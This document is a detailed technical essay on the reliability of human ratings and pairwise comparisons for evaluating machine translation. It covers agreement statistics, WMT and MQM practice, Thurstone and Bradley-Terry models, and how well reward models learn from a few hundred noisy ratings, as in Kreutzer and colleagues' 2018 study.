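Here *r̄<sub>j</sub>* is the average of rater *j*'s scores and *s<sub>j</sub>* is their standard deviation. Rater A averages 3.6 and rater B averages 2.6, and both have a standard deviation of 1.02. After standardization their scores are identical, so the observed disagreement is zero and alpha is 1. Dividing by the standard deviation also corrects for differences in how much of the scale people use. In the 2018 study by Kreutzer and colleagues, standardizing the students' star ratings raised alpha from 0.23 to 0.28.

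Standardization assumes that everyone rated a similar mix of translations. If rater B had received worse translations than rater A, B's lower average would be accurate, and the z-scores would erase a real difference in quality. Rebecca Knowles showed in 2021 that normalizing scores can do harm in the wrong setting, according to *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025). Standardizing can also affect published rankings. In WMT's 2020 evaluation of English-to-German systems, one system came fifth on raw scores and eighth on standardized ones. Standardization is also useless for someone who has rated only one output, as many website users have.

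### How many raters are enough?

Suppose the true differences between translations have variance *V* and the errors in single ratings have variance *E*. The reliability of one rating is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between translations, ρ = *V*/(*V* + *E*). Averaging *n* independent ratings reduces the error variance to *E*/*n*, so the reliability of the average is

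$$\rho_n = \frac{V}{V + E/n} = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of several ratings from the reliability of a single rating. The first few extra raters help most. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.28, the average of two has 0.44, the average of five has 0.66 and the average of sixteen has 0.86. Reaching 0.9 would take 24 raters.

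Alpha is approximately the reliability of a single rating, so it can be used for that value in the formula. Two ratings of the same translation differ only because of their errors, so their expected squared difference is 2*E*. Ratings of different translations also differ because of quality, so their expected squared difference is 2(*V* + *E*). Alpha is about one minus the ratio of these two values, 1 − *E*/(*V* + *E*), which equals *V*/(*V* + *E*). This approximation assumes that all raters are equally noisy and that their errors are independent. Alpha is also uncertain when the sample is small.

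Errors that raters share also count as quality in the formula. The extra 1.5 stars for "Find out how you would survive." would be part of *V*, since it belongs to the translation and doesn't shrink with more raters. Another sixteen people would largely reproduce an average with a reliability of 0.86, including any mistakes that raters share.

### The search for agreement in translation

Translation researchers have changed how they collect ratings several times, often because raters disagreed with each other. In the first WMT evaluation, in 2006, the competing researchers scored translations from 1 to 5 for adequacy (whether the meaning was right) and fluency. From 2008 they ranked translations instead. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that ranking took less effort and led to better agreement.

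WMT returned to scoring single translations in 2017, this time from 0 to 100. This was partly based on work by Yvette Graham and colleagues, who compared a continuous scale with a five-point one for rating fluency in 2013. According to Freitag and colleagues' summary of that work, the continuous scale removed individual preferences and made raters more consistent. Graham and colleagues also showed in 2017 that ratings from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, need filtering to remove false assessments. WMT filtered the ratings in its own evaluations, and in 2020 its English-to-German data had an average of only 0.47 ratings per segment after it removed untrustworthy raters.

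One way to find careless raters is to plant mistakes in what they rate. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of a translation with random words and showed annotators both the original and the damaged version. The original got a higher score 86% of the time. Carelessness may explain some of the remaining 14%, but some of the originals might have been so poor that random words didn't make them much worse.

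A bigger change was to ask raters to mark errors. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a rater highlights each error and labels its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Raters still disagreed. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) describes MQM as notorious for low agreement and reports a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 for English-to-Croatian translations.

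But raters did seem to agree more when they marked errors than when they simply gave a score. Freitag and colleagues had separate groups of six professional translators mark errors (MQM) or give scores on a seven-point scale, with the source text and the whole document in view. For English to German, agreement between pairs of raters averaged 0.58 with MQM (after sorting the scores into seven bins) and 0.30 with the seven-point scale. For Chinese to English, the figures were 0.41 and 0.17. One pair using the seven-point scale had an agreement of 0.008, which is almost none. A likely reason is that people who must point to each error have less room to disagree about what the score is for.

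MQM is slow and requires trained experts, so Kocmi and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, error span annotation. The rater marks errors as minor or major without naming their type, and then gives a score from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. Eight bilingual speakers and ten translators separately rated English-to-German translations by twelve systems and one human, and saw them in the context of the document. The two groups' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.48. (This measure is 1 when one set of scores rises in a straight line with the other. It ignores a constant difference in harshness, so it would be 1 for raters A and B above even without z-scores, and is not comparable with alpha.)

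Two months later, the same annotators rated the same documents again. Their new scores correlated at only 0.40 with their old ones, so they agreed with themselves less than the two groups agreed with each other. The model of a rating predicts the opposite. The annotators may have changed their standards or taken less care the second time. The difference might also be due to chance, since the paper gives no error bars.

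Kocmi and colleagues concluded that their method was more reliable than MQM, both between raters and within one rater, but the evidence is mixed. On Kendall's tau, which measures whether two sets of scores put the translations in the same order, individual raters were more consistent with MQM (0.21) than with the new method (0.15). To measure agreement between different raters, they had to compare their own MQM ratings with WMT's, which came from a different interface and contained over six times as many errors per segment. They acknowledged that the comparison was not like for like.

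### How much do professionals disagree today?

Recent studies still find a lot of disagreement. Riley and colleagues collected MQM ratings of news translations from eight professional translators for Chinese to English and ten for English to German. They measured how often two raters agreed on whether one translation of a segment was better than, worse than or as good as another. The raters agreed about 53% of the time for Chinese to English and about 57% for English to German. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, which would be 33% if raters guessed at random among three equally likely answers.

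The raters then reviewed existing error marks, either their own or a colleague's. When both sets of marks being compared had been reviewed, agreement rose to about 57% and 65%. The raters deleted only about a tenth of their own marks but added 30% to 41% more, so much of the disagreement came from errors they had overlooked the first time. In terms of the model, overlooking errors is a mixture of chance and difficulty. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found a similar result with error span annotation, where 59% of the errors that three annotators marked overlapped. Averaging the three annotators' scores made the results more stable.

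The newest figures come from *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), in which professional translators rated how nine systems and a human translated news, social media posts and videos from English to Japanese. The raters marked errors and gave scores from 0 to 100, using written descriptions of what each range of scores meant. When they saw one translation at a time, two people's scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average, and one person's repeated scores differed by about 10. When they saw three side by side, the average difference between two people's scores was 17 points. WMT (2026) announced that it would use this side-by-side method for its annotations that year.

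The 20-point gap between two professionals rating the same translation is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst of the ten translators, human and machine, whose average scores were 80 and 58. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this implies a standard deviation of about 18 points for a single rating. Nguyen and colleagues had fitted their simulated noise to ratings from crowd workers, who saw a reference and one translation. Their formula also gives about 18 points for a translation with an average score of 73, roughly the average here. The languages and instructions were different, so this doesn't prove that professionals' ratings are as noisy as crowd workers', but it suggests that the simulation's human-level noise was not exaggerated for fairly good translations.

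Evaluators can tolerate this much noise because they mostly want to know which system is better, and they average over hundreds of segments. In the experiment by Kocmi and colleagues, error span annotation ordered 95% of system pairs the same way as WMT's MQM ratings, but for individual segments, Kendall's tau between the two was only about 0.25. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a dependable ranking takes about 950 MQM ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. Training on ratings is more demanding because a model has to learn which individual translations are good, and it can't learn that from a system's average, however accurate.

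### Agreeing on the wrong thing

High agreement doesn't show that ratings are good. If every rater accepted the error marks they were shown, agreement would rise and the ratings would get worse. Riley and colleagues tested how often raters accept wrong marks by planting false ones among the real ones. Professional raters left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translation and 25% in English-to-German, and one rater left 79% unchanged. To keep this from inflating agreement, the researchers measured it only between separate groups of raters who had not seen each other's marks.

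Raters can also share a preference. Freitag and colleagues had raters score a German translation that linguists had made by rewording an existing one as much as possible. Professionals rated it above every machine translation. Crowd workers, using the same seven-point scale, rated it below two of the machine translations, and WMT's raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last of ten. The differences between the crowd's averages were small, so its exact rank there may be due to chance. Still, Freitag and colleagues took the results as support for the view that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to check.

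Ratings also depend on what the raters see. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers compared each translation with an English reference rather than with the Chinese source. They rated only one human translation, and they ranked it below all eight machine systems. The professionals, who had the Chinese text, ranked both human translations in the study above all the machine systems. The crowd averages came from 115 workers and well over a thousand segments per system, so random error is unlikely to explain the reversal.

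In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that their Chinese-to-English system had reached human parity, because bilingual crowd workers' ratings showed no significant difference between its output and a professional translator's. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) objected that the raters were not experts and that they judged sentences without the surrounding text. If a document is about a woman and the system translates one sentence with "he", a rater who sees only that sentence can't tell that the pronoun is wrong.

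## Are comparisons of two outputs more reliable than ratings of one?

In translation, people seem to disagree about as much when they compare two outputs as when they rate one. Comparing has a clear advantage in tasks like judging distances, where people struggle to put a number on what they see. But a comparison shows only which output is better, not by how much, and losing that information can matter more than a small gain in reliability.

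### Where the belief comes from

People who think comparing is easier than scoring often cite Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, from 1927. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the quality of schoolwork. In the simplest version of his law, the probability that someone prefers output *i* to output *j* is

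$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{q_i - q_j}{s}\right)$$

Here *q* is an output's quality, *s* is the standard deviation of the random error in a comparison, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the outputs are equally good, people choose each half the time. If the gap in quality equals *s*, they choose the better one 84% of the time, and if it equals 2*s*, they do so 98% of the time.

The law connects people's choices to the size of the gap. It doesn't imply that comparing is more reliable than scoring, because *s* could be large.

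There is a better theoretical argument for comparisons. In the model of a rating from the previous section, the difference between one person's ratings of two translations is

$$r_{ij} - r_{kj} = (q_i - q_k) + (d_i - d_k) + (\varepsilon_{ij} - \varepsilon_{kj})$$

The rater's habit *h<sub>j</sub>* cancels out, so a harsh person and a generous one can make the same choice, but the random errors remain and their variances add up. Standardizing the ratings also removes harshness, as long as each person has rated enough translations. If people compared translations by privately scoring each one, their choices would be no more accurate than their scores and would contain less information. Comparisons can therefore do better than standardized ratings only if seeing two outputs together changes how people judge them.

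### Four hundred pairs of translations

In a 2018 study, Kreutzer and colleagues tested this on translation. They used two German-to-English systems, one trained on general text and one adapted to TED talks, and selected 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed as much as possible in quality. They measured quality with chrF, an automatic score based on the character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

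Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Another fourteen compared the 400 pairs and could say they had no preference. They all knew German and English well, and they saw the German source but no reference translation. To measure each person's consistency, the researchers showed the second group 100 of the pairs twice and the first group the 200 translations from those pairs twice. The instructions, which Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler reprint in their *Supplementary Material*, did not define a good translation.

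| Krippendorff's alpha | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, standardized | 0.28 | not possible |
| Within one rater | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between raters, without inconsistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 left) | 0.39 (5 of 14 left) |
| Between raters, without disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The last two rows use standardized ratings. Before filtering, raters agreed with each other almost equally in both formats. Standardizing significantly improved the ratings, but they were still not significantly better than the comparisons. The significance test treated every pair of raters as an independent observation, although each person belonged to 13 or 15 pairs, so it probably overstated how certain the differences were.

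People agreed with their own earlier judgments more when they compared two outputs than when they rated one (0.51 against 0.40), but with so few raters this could easily be luck (*p* = 0.16). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.05 in favour of ratings to 0.26 in favour of comparisons. A study would need about 55 raters per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size.

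Raters who compared translations agreed with themselves about twice as well as they agreed with each other. Random error can't explain that gap, so they probably had stable but different preferences. One person may consistently choose the more fluent translation and another the more literal one. Unlike harshness, these preferences don't cancel out in a comparison.

The way the researchers chose the pairs probably raised the measured reliability of both formats. Large gaps in quality make it easier to choose the better translation. They also spread the ratings out, which raises alpha even if the raters are no more careful.

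### What the raters found hard

The students who compared translations found their task slightly easier than those who rated single translations did. The average scores were 5.7 for comparing and 4.8 for rating, on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). So the belief that comparing is easier may be right, but the comparisons weren't clearly more reliable.

Raters of single translations had trouble weighing different types of errors, especially in long sentences with only a few serious ones. One of the translations they disagreed about most described an illness as "not an infection of the rag, but the upper respiratory pathway", where "rag" should have been "throat". A reader can guess most of the meaning, but nothing in the instructions indicates how many stars such a translation should get.

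In comparisons, the difficult cases were translations that were similar or similarly bad. Everyone preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities". But the raters disagreed about these two versions of another sentence, which were otherwise identical:

- "plans that offered the people something between two to 59 different funds"
- "plans that offered people anything between two to 59 different funds"

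The average and spread that Kreutzer and colleagues report imply that the raters split eight to six, and that nobody chose "no preference".

Alpha counts this split as severe disagreement, but the split does little harm, since neither translation is much better than the other. Disagreement about "multi-tent" would be much worse. With star ratings, two people who disagree about a close pair may differ by only one star, which alpha counts as a small disagreement. Alpha is therefore somewhat biased against comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues also calculated alpha with different distance measures for the two formats, so 0.23 and 0.24 are not strictly comparable.

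### Did the ratings win?

In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues described ratings and comparisons as similarly reliable. In their 2020 overview, they wrote that the common assumption that comparisons are more reliable had "turned out to be false" for translation, and cited agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. Both figures exclude inconsistent raters.

The filter drops everyone whose agreement with their own earlier judgments is below a cutoff. This is sensible, because someone who can't reproduce their own judgments is unlikely to agree with anyone else. But the paper gives no reason for its cutoffs, which were 0.49 for ratings and 0.66 for comparisons. They left eight people who rated and five who compared, so the 0.39 reflects agreement among only ten pairs of people. The five were also more consistent with themselves than the eight (0.73 against 0.55), which again suggests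 that they had firm but different preferences.

It isn't clear that this filter improves comparisons. It raises agreement from 0.24 to 0.39 but reduces the number of people from fourteen to five. According to the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of the average comparison therefore falls from about 0.81 to 0.76, while that of the average rating rises from 0.86 to 0.89.

The other filter drops the items with the most varied judgments and keeps at least 70% of all items. It reverses the order, with agreement of 0.35 for comparisons and 0.32 for ratings. This is weak evidence too, since agreement almost has to rise when researchers remove the items people disagree about. The overview wrongly attributes the 0.39 to dropping disputed outputs, but in the 2018 table that figure comes from dropping raters.

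The 2018 description seems right. On a poster about the study, Kreutzer and colleagues reported both that agreement was comparable and that filtered, standardized ratings were the most reliable. Both statements match the figures, but the second depends on where the researchers set the cutoffs. The study gives no good reason to expect comparisons of translations to be more reliable than ratings, and it doesn't show that they are less reliable.

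### When comparing reduces noise

Outside translation, there is better evidence that people judge differently when they compare. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments on Mechanical Turk with 100 people each. They randomly assigned each person either to give every item a number or to choose the larger or better item in each pair. They then turned the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher number, and counted the errors.

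| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time when comparing | Time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
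| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate every time. If people compared by scoring both items in their heads, their choices would have been about as inaccurate as the scores converted into choices. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) likewise concludes that converting scores into choices can replace asking people to compare only if both kinds of judgment have the same random errors.

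The advantage of comparing was largest when people had to estimate on a scale they rarely use, as with the distance between two cities or the frequency of a note. It was only four points for ages, which everyone is used to estimating in years. Taglines and search results are the most similar to translations, because they have no correct score. For these tasks, the "errors" are the share of judgments on which people disagreed, and comparing reduced that share by two and five points. The small difference in the 2018 translation study fits this pattern.

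Comparisons can have fewer errors per judgment and still give less accurate estimates, because each comparison contains less information than a score. Shah and colleagues also analysed how accurately researchers can estimate the quality of *d* items from *n* judgments. With scores, the average squared error per item is *dσ<sub>c</sub>*²/*n*, where *σ<sub>c</sub>* is the noise in a score. With comparisons, the error depends on *d* and *n* in the same way, but it also depends on the noise in a comparison, instead of the noise in a score, and on an extra factor that they could determine only within wide limits. Collecting more data therefore doesn't change which format is better. They recommend testing both formats on a few items with known answers and choosing comparisons if their noise is low enough.

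For a single pair, it's possible to work out the trade-off from Thurstone's law. Let *z* be the gap in quality divided by the noise. The information that one choice gives about the size of the gap, as a share of what a numerical difference with the same noise would give, is

$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)\,(1 - \Phi(z))}$$

where φ is the normal density. For two outputs of nearly equal quality, this is 64%, so it takes about 1.6 choices to learn as much as from one numerical difference. Comparing makes up for this if it reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a fifth. For a gap of twice the noise, the share is only 13%, and it takes almost eight choices. Nearly everyone picks the better output in such a pair, and they would do the same if the gap were twice as large.

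### The same outputs in both formats

The 2018 study used different people for the two formats. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two, with the option of calling them about the same. The researchers also chose systems of similar quality, the reverse of the 2018 design, so close pairs were common.

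They calculated alpha for every format from the same three outcomes: one translation was better, the other was better, or they tied.

| Alpha between raters | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Choosing the better translation barely improved agreement. Marking errors in two translations side by side improved it more, particularly for English to German. Song and colleagues present these results as evidence that comparing improves agreement, but they write in their limitations section that neither side-by-side format improved agreement significantly. The translators had marked errors one translation at a time a year earlier, for another project, so part of the difference may come from experience.

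The study does show that seeing two outputs together helps translators mark errors more consistently. When both translations of a Chinese sentence contained the same error, translators who worked on one at a time marked it consistently only 27% of the time, compared with 68% when the translations were shown side by side. Marking an error in one translation but missing it in the other creates a false difference in quality. Such false differences probably explain why only 7% of the Chinese-to-English pairs tied when translators marked errors one translation at a time, compared with 17% side by side.

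A second translation might also help raters notice omissions. A complete translation next to "Find out how you would survive." would make the missing sentence obvious. But comparing would not help if both systems left the sentence out.

Ratings and comparisons can also seem to contradict each other. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. The preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with people's direct comparisons in about 60% of 500 pairs.

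In most of the cases where ratings and comparisons disagreed, one format produced a tie and the other didn't. The two formats favoured opposite answers in only 14% of all pairs. Raters also often disagreed with each other when using the same format. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 63% agreement. Agreement between ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, is also 63%. Much of the apparent conflict between the formats may therefore be ordinary disagreement between people.

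Some of the disagreement between comparisons and ratings may be real rather than noise. For one pair, people who compared the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated the answers separately penalized the denser one for its density and for not following the instructions. The two formats can draw attention to different qualities, in which case adding raters won't make the results converge.

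The choice of format also affected how well a trained system scored. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both produced by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They then measured how often the chosen answer beat one from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparing, the comparison-trained model raised the share of wins by 11 points and the rating-trained model by 5. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4 and 5 points. The researchers concluded that each format favours systems trained on the same kind of feedback. The evidence is clear only for comparisons, since the one-point difference when people judged by rating could easily be chance.

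### How much better?

Thurstone himself showed that choices can hide the size of a difference. In an example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, people's impressions vary more for specimen B than for specimen A, and most for specimen C. People prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although the gap between B and C is one and a half times as large as the gap between A and B.

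Methods that learn from comparisons usually infer how much better one output is than another from how often people choose each. This requires many judgments of the same pair. Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that his law of comparative judgment ideally applies when one observer judges each pair several hundred times. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that datasets for training chatbots typically have one judgment per pair. They also argue that even perfect frequencies would not show how much better an output is. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the frequencies will be similar even though the medical difference matters far more.

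Suppose a developer is choosing between two models. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has slightly better wording on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but most people would want A. Whitfill and Slocum formalize this problem in a proof. Two developers might agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their comparisons would be identical, so any method that learns only from comparisons must give both of them the same model. If they want different models, that model will be wrong for at least one of them.

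The proof shows that comparisons can fail but not how often. To measure this, Whitfill and Slocum had people judge answers to three prompts and then say which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed only on those prompts. People also stated how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Comparisons alone were usually enough for a standard training method to choose the preferred model, which it did in 83% of 401 cases. A version that used the stated amounts, and so took into account how much better one answer was, did so in 90%.

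The benefit was also modest for a chatbot trained on the full dataset of over 25,000 pairs. On new pairs, both methods favoured the answer people preferred about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. Weighting the pairs by the stated amounts gave 57% for the method that used the amounts and 53% for the one that didn't.

These results don't support star ratings in particular. Whitfill and Slocum object to such scales because five stars are not five times as good as one. They still ask people to compare two answers, but also to give the size of the difference. Their labelers estimated that this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. Nobody actually paid, so the amounts may not reflect what people would give up.

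### Choosing a format

The case for comparisons is strongest when each person judges only a few pairs, because there is too little data to standardize anyone's ratings. Comparisons also make sense when people lack a natural scale, or when a second output exposes errors they would otherwise miss. They also save money. Song and colleagues estimate that simply choosing the better of two translations costs about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time.

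Ratings are more useful than comparisons when the same people judge many outputs, and when it matters whether an output is good enough, since the better of two outputs may still be terrible. Ratings can also show that two outputs are about equally good. If two people give both of two translations three stars, their ratings are useful, but if they felt they had to pick a winner, their choices might just add noise.

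On a website, each visitor sees one output, so the choice is usually between a rating and no feedback. Wang and Shah (2018) proved in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that scores can be useful even when the raters' standards are unknown. But always picking the output with the higher score can be right exactly half the time, no better than chance. Suppose a generous rater would give the translation "I gave my usual talk" five stars and "I thought my usual talk" four, while a harsh rater would give them two and one. The two translations are split between the raters at random. If the generous rater gets "gave", it wins five to one. If the harsh rater gets it, it loses two to four.

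But the correct result has the larger margin. This isn't specific to the example. As long as each rater would give the better translation a higher score, the two possible margins in its favour always add up to a positive number. Wang and Shah therefore pick the higher score with a probability that grows with the margin *m*, for example

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{m}{1+m}\right)$$

This method picks "gave" 90% of the time in the favourable case and 17% in the other, or about 53% on average. The gain over guessing is tiny, but there is always some gain, whatever scales the raters use. The researchers were considering careful work such as peer review, and they warn that people doing quick online tasks may give scores that contradict their own preferences.

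When raters can see two or more outputs together, they can compare and score them at the same time, as the translators did in the side-by-side study by Zouhar and colleagues. The scores still show how much better one translation is than another, and raters can give two translations the same score instead of having to invent a preference.

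## Can a reward model learn from a few hundred noisy ratings?

A reward model can probably learn something useful from a few hundred rated translations, but the best-known demonstration also relied on 90,000 automatic scores. In that 2018 study, Kreutzer and colleagues trained a reward model on those scores and on students' ratings of 800 translations, then used it to improve a translation system by 1.1 BLEU. The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the students' ratings. Later work found that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better system.

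### Why put a model between the people and the system?

The REINFORCE update needs a score for every output the system draws. In the 2018 study, the system drew five translations of each sentence, so one pass over the 153,000 training sentences from TED talks would need about 765,000 scores. Sixteen students can't provide that many, but a reward model can score new translations as fast as the system produces them. Predicting a score is also easier than translating, so it should take fewer examples to learn.

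However, the reward model's scores are trustworthy only for translations similar to those it was trained on. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore limited the system's exploration by using a sampling temperature of 0.5. At that temperature, a word that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, so most samples stayed close to the system's first choice.

They also called their use of "learnability" a "slight misuse" of the term. In learning theory, a problem is learnable if some procedure can get arbitrarily close to the best possible predictor, given enough examples. The 2018 study instead measured how well one kind of network performed on one small dataset.

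### Two ways to train it

With ratings, the reward model learns to predict a number. Kreutzer and colleagues standardized each student's ratings, averaged them for each translation and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. Training then minimized the mean squared error between these targets *r* and the predictions *r̂*:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r(y_i) - \hat{r}(y_i)\big)^2$$

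Suppose raters A and B from the earlier table give "I gave my usual talk" five and three stars. Their z-scores are 1.37 and 0.39, which average 0.88. They give "I thought my usual talk" three stars and one star, for an average z-score of −1.08. If the averages in the data range from −1.57 to 1.37, the rescaled targets are 0.83 and 0.17. A reward model that predicts 0.6 and 0.5 has squared errors of 0.05 and 0.11, so its loss is their mean, 0.08. Training would raise the first prediction and lower the second.

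With comparisons, there is no number to predict. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which resembles Thurstone's law but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. It turns two predicted rewards into the probability that people prefer one output:

$$\hat{P}(y^1 \succ y^2) = \frac{e^{\hat{r}(y^1)}}{e^{\hat{r}(y^1)} + e^{\hat{r}(y^2)}}$$

Training compares this probability with *Q*, the share of raters who actually preferred that output:

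$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{PW}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[Q(y_i^1 \succ y_i^2)\log \hat{P}(y_i^1 \succ y_i^2) + Q(y_i^2 \succ y_i^1)\log \hat{P}(y_i^2 \succ y_i^1)\Big]$$

Predictions of 0.6 for "gave" and 0.5 for "thought" imply that 52.5% of people would prefer "gave". Every rater preferred it, so *Q* is 1 and the loss is −log 0.525, or 0.64. If training widens the gap between the predictions from 0.1 to 2, the predicted share rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. For a pair on which the raters split eight to six, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(8/6), or 0.29.

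The loss depends only on the gap between the two predicted scores, so predictions of 100.6 and 100.5 would have the same loss as 0.6 and 0.5. You therefore can't tell from a single score whether an output is good. When raters are unanimous, the loss also keeps falling as the gap grows. Tan and Monz (2025) found that rewards grew without limit when they trained a translation metric, *ReMedy*, this way, so they added a penalty for rewards above 3 or below −3.

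### What the 2018 study found

Kreutzer and colleagues tested the reward models on 1,314 other translations of TED talks by correlating the predicted rewards with TER. Lower TER is better, so a good reward model should show a strong negative correlation. For comparison, they also used sentence-level BLEU to simulate judgments of the same 800 translations and trained reward models on those.

They then used each reward model to adapt a German-to-English system from general text to TED talks. The system started at 27.0 BLEU.

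| Training signal | Correlation with TER, simulated | Correlation with TER, human | BLEU, simulated | BLEU, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model from ratings | −0.26 | −0.22 | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Reward model from comparisons | −0.13 | −0.13 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| The 800 scores directly, no reward model | – | – | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Unlimited exact scores, no reward model | – | – | 32.5 | – |

The correlations are weak. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of −0.22 means that the reward model orders two random translations the same way as TER about 57% of the time, and a correlation of −0.13 means about 54%. Chance alone would shift each correlation by around 0.03, so the gap between human and simulated ratings may not be real.

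It's surprising that such an inaccurate reward model helped at all. The correlation may even overstate how useful it was, because it compares translations of different sentences. A reward model could get a decent correlation just by recognizing which German sentences are hard to translate, but to improve the translation system it has to identify the best of several translations of the same sentence. The correlation might also understate how well a reward model had learned what people value, because TER penalizes good translations that differ from the reference.

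The gain of 1.1 BLEU is a fifth of the gain from unlimited exact scores. Training on the reference translations gained up to 7 points. Training with the reward model still worked better than training directly on the 800 ratings, which overfitted.

Human ratings worked almost as well as simulated ones, so noise was not the main limitation. The small number of translations seems to have mattered much more.

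Kreutzer and colleagues argued that reliable ratings make a better reward model, which makes a better translation system, but their filtering experiment provides little support for this. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters greatly improved agreement, but the correlation with TER improved only from −0.22 to −0.23, and BLEU stayed at 28.1. This isn't surprising because the reward model trained on averages, which the filter made only slightly more reliable.

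### Did 800 translations suffice?

The claim that a few hundred ratings were enough needs several qualifications, the most important being that the reward model also trained on automatically scored translations. Kreutzer and colleagues took 10,000 sentences of general text, had the system produce nine translations of each, and scored all 90,000 against references with sentence-level BLEU. In training, they drew 80% of examples from this set and 20% from the students' ratings. Each rated translation still came up about 28 times as often as each automatically scored one, so the ratings were not negligible. But they added the automatic scores because the reward model would otherwise have overfitted to the ratings.

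Neither the paper nor its supplement reports the obvious control, a reward model trained on the 90,000 automatic scores alone. If that model had also brought the system to 28 BLEU, the students' ratings would have been unnecessary. The results for comparisons make this a real possibility, since replacing the students' judgments with simulated ones changed the correlation only from −0.1310 to −0.1307. The small change could be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if the reward model learned mostly from the automatic scores. The students' ratings are public in Heidelberg University's *HumanMT* collection, so someone could still run the control.

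The main results also lack a control with random rewards. This gap is probably less serious, because a constant reward added almost nothing when Kiegeland and Kreutzer adapted a different system to TED talks.

The researchers also used reference translations of TED talks to select the 400 pairs for the students to judge and to tune the reward model on another 1,200 translations. They used a development set of 6,969 sentences with references to choose the learning rate and temperature and to decide when to stop training. A developer who had no references for the new domain would have to make these choices some other way.

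Half of the rated translations came from a system that had already trained on TED references. This matters most for the 27.5 BLEU reached by training directly on the ratings. That training raises the probability of those translations, which teaches the system to imitate a better one and could help even if the ratings were uninformative.

The description "800 ratings" is misleading because sixteen students rated each translation. The reward model's targets summarized 12,800 judgments, or 16,000 including the repeats. A deployed system often gets only one rating for an output, which is much noisier than a summary of sixteen.

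One rating each of 12,800 translations might well have worked better than sixteen ratings each of 800. Each translation's rating would be noisier, but the reward model would train on far more sentences and errors, and it can average out random noise across similar translations. The 2018 study didn't test this comparison, although it is closer to the choice a company with many users faces.

### Are ratings easier to learn from than comparisons?

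Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that ratings are more useful than comparisons for estimating translation quality. Their rating-based reward model did better on both measures, but it had twice as many targets as the comparison-based model (800 rather than 400), each averaged over slightly more people (sixteen rather than fourteen).

The automatic scores may have put comparisons at a further disadvantage. To simulate a preference, the researchers put two sentence-level BLEU scores into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the rewards. If those scores run from 0 to 1, the formula gives a perfect translation only a 73% preference over a worthless one, and a translation scoring 0.6 a 55% preference over one scoring 0.4. If the auxiliary data used the same formula, most of the comparison-based model's training examples had preferences close to 50%. The researchers suggested that these simulated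 preferences conveyed less information than the choices of several people.

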